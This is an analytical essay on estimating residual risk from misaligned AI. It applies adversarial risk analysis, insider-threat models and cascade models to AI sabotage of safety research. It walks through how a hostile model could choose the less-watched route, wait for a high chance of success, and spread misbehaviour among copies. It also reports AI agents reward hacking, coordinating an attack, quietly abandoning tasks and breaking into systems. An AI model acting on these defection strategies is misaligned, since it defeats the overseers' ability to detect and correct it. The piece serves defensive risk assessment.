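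Ord's own estimates suggest that people are far from keeping to such a budget. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10 over the next century, and the total from all causes at about 1 in 6. In his numerical example, the risk for the whole future was 9.5%, which AI alone would exceed in a single century. These figures are judgments too, and a developer cannot keep to a budget without a credible way of estimating how much risk each model adds.

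### Whether precaution forbids everything

The risk of doing without a technology, as in the understaffed care home, is the basis of the best-known criticism of the precautionary principle. Under this principle, people should avoid a possibly harmful activity until someone has shown it to be safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong version "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk and is therefore forbidden. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and ignore the rest. If a government bans a new drug because of its side effects, for example, people easily overlook the patients the drug would have cured.

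Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but the harm does not spread to everyone else. If the precautionary principle applies only to global ruin, it no longer forbids every option. Going without a new technology may do serious harm, but people can usually recover from it, so the principle favours waiting.

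This reply fails if waiting also carries a risk of ruin, and Ord's figures imply that it does. He puts the total risk this century at 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10, which leaves about 7% from everything else, including engineered pandemics. A powerful AI might help to prevent some of these catastrophes. Even if it prevented all of them, a 10% risk from the AI itself would leave humanity worse off over the century. But if the risk from AI were only 1%, the AI would need to remove about an eighth of the other risks to make up for it. The choice between building the AI and waiting depends on the size of both risks, so it cannot be made on precaution alone.

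Taleb and colleagues distrust such trades. They warn that new interventions against a threat of ruin tend to create new dangers, and they prefer to remove whatever is causing the threat. For AI, this favours stopping development over building a powerful system to deal with other risks. It also counts against Yudkowsky's own argument in *AGI Ruin* that the first group to align a powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act" that stopped anyone else from building a dangerous one. Such an act would be an enormous intervention with consequences nobody could test in advance.

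Yudkowsky proposed this because he thought one developer's refusal would achieve little. He expected that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. A company that stops on its own may therefore only change who takes the risk. So Yudkowsky and Soares now call for a worldwide halt, and MIRI's online resources for their book include a draft treaty. A halt would also carry risks, because governments would have to detect violations and enforce the treaty against countries that ignored it. Defenders of a halt can answer that most enforcement mistakes would leave someone alive to correct them, although a war between nuclear powers might not.

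### Refusing any risk and distrusting every estimate

People may refuse to build a powerful AI today because they think no risk is acceptable, or because they think no credible estimate of the risk is low enough. Yudkowsky gives only the second reason. *AGI Ruin* says he would accept a powerful AGI capable of a pivotal act if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, a far higher risk than most people who defend residual risk would tolerate. His *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), also describes the aim as "not perfect safety", but merely not killing literally everyone. He thinks that present methods come nowhere near even this, and that nobody has good grounds for believing otherwise.

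Taleb and colleagues come much closer to the first claim, since they want people to treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable". Suppose the AI company could prove that its model had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction over its lifetime. Yudkowsky should be delighted, while a strict reader of Taleb and colleagues should still refuse because the company had not ruled out ruin altogether. If the company had only estimated the figure from tests on weaker models, both would refuse.

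Yudkowsky himself names a level of residual risk as a target, so he accepts that such a target is coherent. He objects that developers cannot know whether they have reached it. Better evidence could therefore, in principle, change his answer.

One commenter on Barak's post, who shares much of this scepticism, says that either of two achievements would substantially change their expectations, but probably not their overall view. Developers could make it very rare for today's models to lie in their reasoning, delete whole codebases or answer requests they should refuse. Or researchers could fully explain the workings of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards.

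## Whether a failure rate exists when the system chooses when to fail

When Yudkowsky says he would accept a 50% chance of disaster, he assumes that such a chance exists, even if nobody can calculate it. That is a safe assumption for a levee, because the height of the river does not depend on where the levee is weak. A model deciding whether to sabotage its developers' research might study their safeguards first, and the chance of the safeguards failing would then depend on what it learned.

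### Risk calculations for machines and weather

Engineers usually estimate the chance of a failure with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the ways a system could fail, estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, and combine the results. A common version multiplies three factors:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), people may have first used this approach in the nineteenth century, to forecast floods on the Thames. For a flood, the threat is the chance per year that the river reaches a given level, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee then fails, and the consequence is the resulting damage. If very high water has a 1% chance per year, the levee then has a 10% chance of failing, and its failure would cause $500 million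 of damage, the expected loss is $500,000 a year.

Analysts have separate evidence for each factor. River records may cover only 50 to 100 years, so analysts also use traces of ancient floods in the landscape to estimate the size of a thousand-year flood. Engineers model the strength of the levee, but they can be badly wrong. During Hurricane Katrina, parts of the New Orleans defences collapsed at water levels below their design limit because the soil under them was weaker than the engineers had expected. Even mature assessments are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten. But analysts know roughly where the uncertainty comes from, and they can compare their predictions with what later happens.

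The calculation is fairly simple because the threat does not depend on the vulnerability. Raising a city's levee does not change the weather. People do respond to the levee, since better protection encourages them to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a flood gets through. But strengthening the rest of the levee does not make the flood move to the weakest stretch.

### Attackers who can see the defences

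The US Department of Homeland Security used the same formula for terrorism. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula ignores possible correlations between its three factors. Cox also thought it was a mistake to assign probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents instead of modelling how they pursue their goals and adapt.

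The AI company that uses its model for safety research has the same problem. Suppose the model could sabotage the research by hiding a bug in the code (route A) or by misreporting the result of an experiment (route B). Reviewers miss 1% of the bugs and 30% of the false reports. In the company's records of past attempts, 90% used route A and 10% used route B. Averaged over those attempts, the safeguards fail

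0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

of the time. A model that knows how the reviewers work will misreport results every time, and it will succeed 30% of the time.

The 3.9% average is correct, but the company could waste a lot of money trying to reduce it. If reviewers caught every bug, the average would fall to 3.0%, but the informed model would still succeed 30% of the time. If they instead missed half as many false reports, the average would fall to 2.4% and the informed model's success rate to 15%.

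Sometimes an attacker has so many routes that closing most of them does no good. If a defender can fully protect nine of ten equally valuable buildings, doing so cuts the expected loss from a single random strike by 90%, but it does nothing against an attacker who can see which building is unprotected. Bier and Gutfraind call a system "defensible" if a modest investment would significantly reduce the damage (*Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, 2019). If it would not, they suggest the defender consider other strategies, such as deterrence or a better emergency response.

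### What the attacker knows

Keeping the defences secret would not solve the problem, because attackers may also know more than the defender about their own options. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example with two attack plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. Without any defence, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which would cut deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would cut deaths from either to 200,000.

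If the attackers know only these odds, they will choose B, and the defender should concentrate on B, which saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 from splitting the budget. Now suppose the attackers can find out in advance whether B will work. They will use B if it will work, which has a 60% chance, and A if it won't. Concentrating on B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but splitting the budget now saves 576,000, because it also protects against A. The defender should therefore split the budget, even though its estimates of the two plans haven't changed.

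Records of past attacks can mislead a defender too. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11% of the time, so the defender wants to strengthen the defences against A. But the attackers sent their elite members on most of the A attacks and their ordinary members on nearly all of the B attacks:

| Attackers | Success rate of type A | Success rate of type B |
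|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |
| All | 46% | 11% |

Both groups did about twice as well with type B. Better defences against type A would push them towards type B, which works better for them. An AI company could make the same mistake if it pooled the records of weak and strong models.

An estimate can become wrong because the attackers have read it. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attackers avoid the top two, since the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, which may be too hard. They choose the third, so the ranking is wrong whatever its order. If the attackers instead trust the defender's analysis and choose the attack it rates most likely to succeed, a random ranking will predict their choice as well as an expert one. A model with access to its developer's internal documents could use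 a risk assessment in either way.

The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk treated terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events, according to the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. The Council concluded that the probability that an adversary takes a particular action "should be an output of analysis, not an input", and advised against using the assessment until the department had corrected this and other faults. In 2010 the Council found that none of the department's risk analysis methods, except those for natural disasters, was yet adequate to support its decisions.

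### Waiting for a better chance

An adversary may also be able to choose when to act. Suppose an agent gains G if its sabotage succeeds, loses C if someone catches it, and gains and loses nothing if it does not try. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pG − (1 − p)C on average. The agent should therefore act only if

p > C / (G + C)

If the system would lose nine times as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding (C = 9G), it should wait until its chance of success is above 90%.

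An agent that defects only when its chance of success exceeds 80% could complete a million tasks perfectly because its chance never rose that high. An honest model could have the same record. If a company thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance its model was waiting to defect, the company should still put the chance at 5% after the million tasks.

The care robot's 10,000 harmless jobs were good evidence only if its future jobs would be like its past ones. If an agent waits to cause harm until it has more than a 90% chance of getting away with it, the first job that offers that chance is unlike all the earlier ones. Because the chance is so high, the record will probably still look clean after the agent acts.

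Brown and Cox use a similar threshold to argue that the chance of an attack succeeding "given that it occurs" depends on how patient the attacker is. Suppose the defences stay the same, but the chance of success changes every day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. An attacker who picks a day at random succeeds half the time. One who waits for a chance of at least 50% waits about two days and succeeds 75% of the time. One who waits for at least 90% waits about ten days and succeeds 95% of the time.

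Harsher consequences for getting caught will lead the agent to make fewer attempts, but the company will also catch a smaller share of them and get less warning. If C rises from 9G to 99G, for example, the agent waits for a 99% chance of success.

The threshold also depends on what the agent expects to happen if it does nothing. A model that expects its developers to retrain it soon might see waiting as a loss. If it loses D by doing nothing, its threshold falls to (C − D)/(G + C). With C = 9G and D = 5G, it would act at any chance of success above 40%. If it expects a much better opportunity next month, its threshold rises. A company is therefore most likely to get a warning from a model that is impatient or overestimates its chances.

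Most misbehaviour that developers have seen so far does not look like a model waiting for the right moment to fail. The Claude models that broke into real systems, for example, were trying to complete security tests that people had given them. A failure rate makes sense for behaviour like this, because testers can repeat a challenge and count the runs in which a model attacks real targets. The count would be much less informative about a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test.

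### Modelling the adversary

In 2009 David Ríos Insua, Jesus Ríos and David Banks proposed adversarial risk analysis, which addresses much of this criticism. The defender does not know the attacker's aims and beliefs, so they assign probabilities to the possibilities and work out what the attacker would do in each case. They use the results to calculate the probability of an attack instead of estimating it directly.

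*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) divides the defender's uncertainty into three parts, illustrated by two people making sealed bids for a rare book. One bidder, Daphne, may not know the book's condition. This is aleatory uncertainty, which concerns the outcome once both sides have made their choices. She has epistemic uncertainty about her rival, Apollo, because she does not know how much he values the book or how much money he has. She also has concept uncertainty, because she does not know how he decides what to bid. He might calculate his best bid or just offer some fraction of what the book is worth to him.

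The defender usually does the calculation by simulation. They draw one possible set of aims and beliefs for the attacker, work out the attacker's best action against the planned defences, and repeat this many times with new draws. The share of draws in which the attacker chooses a particular action is the defender's probability for that action. The defender can recalculate this probability for any other set of defences.

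Suppose the AI company thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is hostile. A hostile model's loss from getting caught might be 0.5, 1, 3 or 9 times its gain from success, and the company considers these four cases equally likely. By the formula for waiting, the model would act once its chance of success exceeded 33%, 50%, 75% or 90%, respectively.

If the safeguards give the model a 40% chance of success, it will try only in the first case. The probability of an attempt is then a quarter of 5%, or 1.25%, and the probability of successful sabotage is 0.5%. If the company relaxes the safeguards and the model's chance of success rises to 80%, it will try in three of the four cases. The probability of an attempt rises to 3.75%, and that of successful sabotage to 3%. Doubling the model's chance of success therefore makes the risk six times as high, whereas a company that treated the probability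 of an attempt as fixed would have expected the risk only to double.

One assessment can include both random and deliberate threats. Rios Insua and colleagues assess a small document-management company that faces fires, computer viruses and a competitor who might flood its website with traffic. They treat the fires and viruses as random, since most viruses aren't aimed at a particular victim, but they model the competitor's attack as a decision. An AI developer could similarly use observed failure rates to assess its system's ordinary mistakes, and model the adversary's decisions to assess the risk of sabotage.

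The method takes a lot of work, partly because the attacker may also be modelling the defender. Apollo's best bid depends on what he thinks Daphne will bid, which depends on what he thinks she expects from him. Banks and colleagues cite evidence that people rarely reason more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess. That makes human opponents easier to model, but a capable AI might reason more levels deep than people do.

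### Insiders

*Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) applies adversarial risk analysis to employees and contractors who attack their own organisation. This is probably the closest existing application to a misaligned model, which Shah and colleagues treat as an untrusted insider. As in Rios Insua and colleagues' model of cyberattacks, the insider typically knows about the safeguards before deciding whether and how to attack, and the organisation then responds. The organisation chooses its safeguards by working backwards. It first works out its best response to each attack, then what the insider is likely to do, and then which safeguards to adopt.

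Their first model takes into account whether the organisation identifies the attacker, since it may discover an attack without finding out who was responsible. For example, a firm that learns somebody has passed secrets to a competitor can make the same leak harder to repeat, but the person who did it still works there and may try something else. Similarly, an AI company that finds a dangerous bug in its code might be unable to tell whether its model put it there on purpose. It could fix the bug but would not know whether to keep using the model.

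The second model adds the organisation's culture. Monitoring can make employees feel that their employer distrusts them, and they may then ignore security procedures or find ways around them, which makes it easier for an insider to succeed. An AI company could have the same problem if its staff found checking the model's work so tedious that they stopped doing it properly.

There is little data on insider attacks, partly because many organisations report them only when the law requires it, so analysts have to rely on judgment about what insiders want. That judgment is familiar when the insiders are employees, because people steal for money or out of resentment, and most are afraid of prison. A company has no comparable experience of what a misaligned model would count as a gain or a loss. It can ask the model, but a hostile model might lie.

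The concept uncertainty may be even larger. The formula for waiting describes an agent that consistently weighs its gains against its losses, and a model might not do this. The copies of Claude that quietly stopped working on a task they disliked wrote down their reasons where staff could read them, which a careful saboteur would not have done. A later model might be more calculating, so the company would need to assign a probability to each way of making decisions.

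### Planning for the worst case

A defender who does not trust any of these judgments can plan for the worst case instead. The National Research Council suggested one such approach for bioterrorism. The defender invests in defences, the attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is already in place. The defender chooses the investments that minimise the damage from the worst attack. The Council called this "very conservative" but thought that good management requires it.

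This approach requires no probabilities for the attacker's aims. It assumes that the attacker wants exactly what the defender most wants to prevent, and an attacker who wants something else will do no more damage. Control research makes a similar assumption when it treats the model as hostile. In the example with two routes, the worst-case chance of success is 30%, whatever the model's aims.

However, planning for the worst case can be wasteful if the threat is really random. Eisenberg and Alderson (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, compare designs for a small power grid that faces three kinds of blackout. Each design eliminates one of them:

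| Blackout | Probability | Lost supply | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10% | 15 MWh | 1.5 MWh |
| Large | 5% | 20 MWh | 1 MWh |
| Severe | 0.1% | 1,000 MWh | 1 MWh |

An operator who wants to minimise the expected loss should eliminate the moderate blackout, since this saves more energy on average if storms cause the blackouts. An operator planning for the worst case should eliminate the severe one. A saboteur who can cause any of the three may well choose the severe blackout, so the 0.1% is no longer much of a guide to how likely it is.

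Banks and colleagues criticise game theory for a similar pessimism, because opponents are often less ruthless and calculating than it assumes. An AI company that always planned for the worst case might spend most of its safety budget guarding against sabotage that its model had no tendency to attempt.

The defender also has to decide what the attacker can do. Analysts of power grids often assume that an attacker can disable at most k components. Eisenberg and Alderson point out that a small change in k can completely change which components seem critical. For an AI model, the equivalent of k would be its skills and its access to the company's systems. Worst-case planning therefore requires an estimate of what the model can do rather than what it wants. If it could cause an irreversible catastrophe, making that catastrophe less likely does not improve the worst case. The company would have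 to make the catastrophe impossible, perhaps by not using the model, which brings worst-case planning close to the strictest position on misalignment.

Brown and Cox recommend a less extreme approach, in which the defender identifies the range of attack probabilities consistent with what they know, then chooses the defence with the lowest expected loss at the worst point in that range. For instance, the AI company might be confident only that its model has a 1% to 10% chance of being hostile, and have no idea how patient a hostile model would be. The risk of successful sabotage is then at most 4% with safeguards that give a hostile model a 40% chance of success, and at most 8% with the weaker safeguards. The company no longer needs an exact probability that its model is hostile, but it still has to justify the 10% upper limit.

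### Undefined or conditional

A defender of the formula replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that the probabilities of an attacker's actions can be "mathematically unmeasurable" with respect to the defender's information. This might seem to make the risk undefined.

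The defender's information does not determine how likely the attacker is to act, but the defender can still average over the things the attacker might know. In Brown and Cox's own example, only the attackers find out whether plan B will work, yet Brown and Cox calculate a 60% chance that the attackers will choose it. They can do this because they specify what the attackers might learn and how likely each finding is. When the defender does not know what the attackers can research, Brown and Cox give a range of probabilities instead.

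A residual risk of sabotage can therefore be defined, but only given assumptions about the adversary. A trained model whose weights do not change has a definite probability of producing each possible response to a given input. If the company could fix every input the model would ever receive, there would be a true probability that the model would commit sabotage at some point. In practice, the inputs depend on what jobs the company gives the model, what access it has and what it has already done, so the failure rate depends on these as well as on the safeguards.

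The rate of card fraud is conditional too, because it depends on how thieves respond to the bank's checks. But the bank does not need an elaborate model of the thieves, because any change in their methods soon shows up in its losses. The AI company lacks such data, so it has to make assumptions, and its risk estimate depends heavily on them. With the stronger safeguards, the risk of successful sabotage is a tenth of the chance that the model is hostile. It is 0.05% if that chance is 0.5%, 0.5% if the chance is 5%, and 5% if the chance is 50%.

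A model that reads the company's estimates is a harder case, but the company can sometimes know how well its safeguards work without predicting what the model will do. Suppose the model can sabotage either code or experiments, and always picks whichever the company calls less likely. Any forecast that favours one will then be wrong. But if the company moves some reviewers from code to experiments until they miss 10% of the sabotage in each, the model's attempts will succeed 10% of the time whichever it picks.

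A coherent target would therefore have to include assumptions about the adversary. The company could aim for at most a 0.5% chance of successful sabotage, assuming a 5% chance that the model is hostile, a 40% chance that an attempt succeeds, and the four equally likely values for how much the model would lose if caught. If a new model had an 80% chance of getting past the same reviewers, the company would have missed its target even before that model did anything wrong.

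## Whether failures share a cause and build on one another

An AI company may run thousands of copies of its model at once, each on a different piece of safety research. A risk target for a single sabotage attempt does not determine the total risk across all the copies. A bank can add up its expected frauds fairly easily because most of them come from different thieves with different skills. Adding up the risk from copies of a model is harder because they all have the same weights, so their failures may share a cause.

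### Why copies of a model are not independent attackers

Two copies can still behave differently, because they receive different inputs and a model usually chooses its words partly at random. But if a certain kind of request makes one copy likely to plant a bug, it makes every other copy equally likely to plant one. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one underlying fault makes several copies or safeguards fail together.

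Two hypothetical cases show how much this matters. In both, the company gives its model 10 million tasks, and the expected number of breaches is 10. In the first case, breaches are independent, and each task has a one-in-a-million chance of one. The chance of completing all 10 million tasks without a breach is then 0.999999^10,000,000, or about 0.005%.

In the shared-fault world, there is a 99% chance that the model is sound and never causes a breach. There is a 1% chance that it is bad and causes a breach on one task in 10,000. The average is again 10 breaches, but the actual total is either zero or about 1,000.

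| | Independent world | Shared-fault world |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of breaches | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one breach | 99.995% | 1% |
| Typical number if there are any | About 10 | About 1,000 |
| Chance of more than 50 | Practically zero | 1% |

Whether a shared fault is worse than independent ones depends on the harm. A company that could survive 50 breaches but not 1,000 is much safer in the independent world. But if a single breach would be irreversible, the company should prefer the shared-fault world, where it has a 99% chance of avoiding any breach.

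A shared fault also makes breaches more informative. In the shared-fault world, a single breach proves that the model is bad and raises the chance of a breach on the next task from one in a million to one in 10,000, whereas in the independent world it leaves that chance unchanged. If staff noticed the breach and immediately withdrew every copy, they would avoid nearly all of the other 999 breaches. Early testing also helps, because 50,000 tasks without a breach would lower the chance that the model is bad from 1% to about 0.007%.

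This works only if the breaches happen one at a time and the bad model fails at random. A company that ran all 10 million tasks on the same afternoon would have no time to learn from the first breach, and a model that misbehaves only when it has a good opportunity could easily pass the 50,000 tasks.

### Safeguards that fail together

A common cause can also defeat several safeguards at once. If three safeguards each miss 1% of sabotage attempts and fail independently, one attempt in a million gets past all three. That rises to one in 100 if they all miss the same attempts.

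*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic evidence against assuming that failures are independent. It tested N-version programming, a method for making software more reliable in which several people separately write a program to the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers had already used a two-program version to control the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310. The method works very well if the programs fail independently, because two programs will then rarely be wrong about the same input.

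Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that they had good reason to trust.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed more than one test in 1,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed. In the most striking pair, a program from California failed all 323 tests that a program from Virginia failed, though the two would probably never have failed on the same test if their failures had been independent.

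The students made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

This was one experiment on one problem, with short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

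A company could try to show by testing that its safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that this is impossible when the required reliability is extremely high. If two safeguards each fail one time in a million, independence implies that both fail together one time in a trillion. The company would need about three trillion tests without a joint failure to support that figure.

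The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with N-version programming again, because language models make it easy to write many versions of a program. Programs from the same model may well share more mistakes than programs written by 27 students. Similarly, when a company uses one copy of a model to check another, the reviewer may accept the same wrong argument or, if the model is hostile, let sabotage through on purpose. Claude did the reviewing when Anthropic searched old transcripts for break-ins, so any blind spot in the model could have affected both the incidents and the search for them. A reviewer from another developer would probably be better, but two models trained on much of the same text may still share some mistakes.

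### When one breach causes another

In the shared-fault world, breaches have the same cause but do not affect each other. In other cases, a breach can make later ones easier, for instance if a model gains extra permissions or leaves instructions that other copies read.

A branching process is a simple way to model this. Let m be the average number of further breaches that each breach directly causes. The first breach causes m more, those cause m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is

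1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)

A small reduction in m lowers the total most when m is close to 1. Reducing m from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the total from 10 to 5, but reducing m from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the total only from 2 to about 1.7.

If m is above 1, the chain can grow without limit, although it may also die out early by luck. Suppose the number of breaches that each breach causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. The chain dies out only if every chain that starts from the first breach's direct successors does too, so the chance q of dying out is the smallest solution of

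q = e^(m(q − 1))

At m = 1.5, q is about 42%, so the chance of unbounded growth is 58%. With ten separate first breaches, the chance that at least one leads to unbounded growth is 99.98%.

A limit on first breaches therefore means little without a value for m. Ten first breaches a year would lead to about 20 breaches in total if m were 0.5 and about 100 if it were 0.9. If m were 1.5, ten would almost certainly be too many, and even one probably would be.

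This model is only an illustration, since nobody has measured m, the average number of further breaches each breach causes, for sabotage by AI models. A real chain also could not grow forever, because the number of copies and systems is limited and staff would eventually respond. The model also assumes that m is known. Suppose the company thinks there is a 90% chance that m is 0.5 and a 10% chance that it is 1.5. Using the average, 0.6, gives an expected total of only 2.5 breaches and misses the 5.8% chance that a single breach starts a chain that keeps growing.

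### What raises or lowers m

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how such a chain might start. A model with mostly benign aims might adopt dangerous ones only on rare inputs, such as an unusually ambitious task, so pre-deployment tests could easily miss them. A copy that adopted those aims might then influence other copies through shared code or the internet. The post describes this as the most plausible way for AI models to become consistently hostile in the near future, though still quite unlikely with current models. One of its examples is when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

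Persistence raises m, because what one breach leaves behind can keep causing others. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of AI agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. If the library had saved only proofs that passed a second check, m might have stayed close to zero.

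Access also matters, since a copy that can change only its own files has few ways to affect other copies. Redwood Research thinks current models are limited mainly because they are unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning. It expects these limits to weaken soon, and companies may also give models more lasting memory and wider access to company work.

A breach can affect models that do not exist yet. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests one possible route, the text from which a model first learns, and reports that models trained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved notably worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and no saboteur wrote the documents. Still, a model that writes training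 data for its successor could influence every copy of that successor. Developers could also use this route to spread good behaviour, which could lower m.

Detecting and repairing a breach lowers m by ending the breach before it causes more. Suppose each breach leads to another every 10 days until somebody repairs the damage. If they take 5 days to do so, m is 0.5, and if they take 15 days, m is 1.5. If a breach went unnoticed for seven months, as one of the break-ins by Claude models did, m would be about 21.

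The repair also has to address the cause. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post for the first anniversary of the book, cites a description of several secret AI "civilizations" that formed, disappeared and formed again over the summer of 2026. Shutting down the copies that misbehaved ends one chain of failures, but another can start if the company runs the same model on the same tasks.

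### Shared causes and contagion in practice

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had a shared cause and spread from agent to agent. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 made contact through an improvised message board. More than 50 joined within a few hours of the first message, and about 700 later took part in the attack.

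Many of these agents had the same reason to misbehave, because their tasks were accidentally impossible and they were looking for a way to cheat. They also coordinated deliberately. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. According to Redwood Research, which had a staff member on the investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most of the rest probably came from a single unreleased model, so many of the agents may also have had the same weights.

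It is hard to tell from this how contagious the behaviour was. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. If the 700 agents would have misbehaved without the board, their number reflects a common cause. But if most of them misbehaved only because of the board, m must have been well above 1 for several days.

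An experiment can separate these explanations by changing what an agent sees and keeping everything else the same. Vaid (2026) did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told the agent to report any task it could not complete. In many of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' work.

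When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents who saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" and 4% among those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced further cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

The cheating also had a common cause. In the first round, while the record was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given the sentence. A company that saw a whole team cheat might blame contagion when the cause was a sentence every agent had read.

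Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so m seems to depend heavily on the task.

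It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Timing and memory strongly affected whether the cheating continued. In one experiment, a warning from an honest agent cut cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label, but 82% of agents still cheated when the system had already accepted the cheat. In another, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they stayed in the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Restarting an agent with a clean memory may therefore be an easy way to lower m, at least for this kind of cheating.

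These results do not show that agents will conspire. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the agents could have copied it without sharing an aim, either because the label looked like permission or because the cheat showed them code that worked. When the cheater posted a message recommending the cheat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message, so there was no sign that one agent could persuade others to join in. The Hugging Face attack is much better evidence of deliberate coordination, though METR found that those agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool their test's scoring. A hostile model that planned its own spread might have a much higher m than either case suggests, or a lower one if it stayed quiet to avoid detection.

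### Whether most of the danger comes from mostly aligned models

If rare lapses can spread, a model that behaves well almost all the time could still be dangerous. In November 2026 researchers debated whether most of the existential risk from misalignment comes from models like this. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, put forward three claims:

1. Current models try to do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs.
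2. This will remain true up to early superintelligence.
3. Even if it does, the existential risk from misalignment is above 10%, because of what models do on the remaining inputs.

RohanS gave the first claim a probability of about 90%, and the second about 80% if the first is true, so the probability that both are true is about 72%. RohanS also believed the third claim, but saw a 20% chance of changing their mind within six months.

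The first claim is controversial. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that models often exaggerate what they have done, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger or harder tasks. If that is right, these lapses are concentrated in the kind of work an AI company would give a model doing safety research. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about later ones. He might therefore accept the first claim and doubt the second.

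The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the first claim would also be true of human slaves. Slaves mostly obeyed their owners, but this was no evidence that they shared their owners' aims, and some rebelled when they had the chance.

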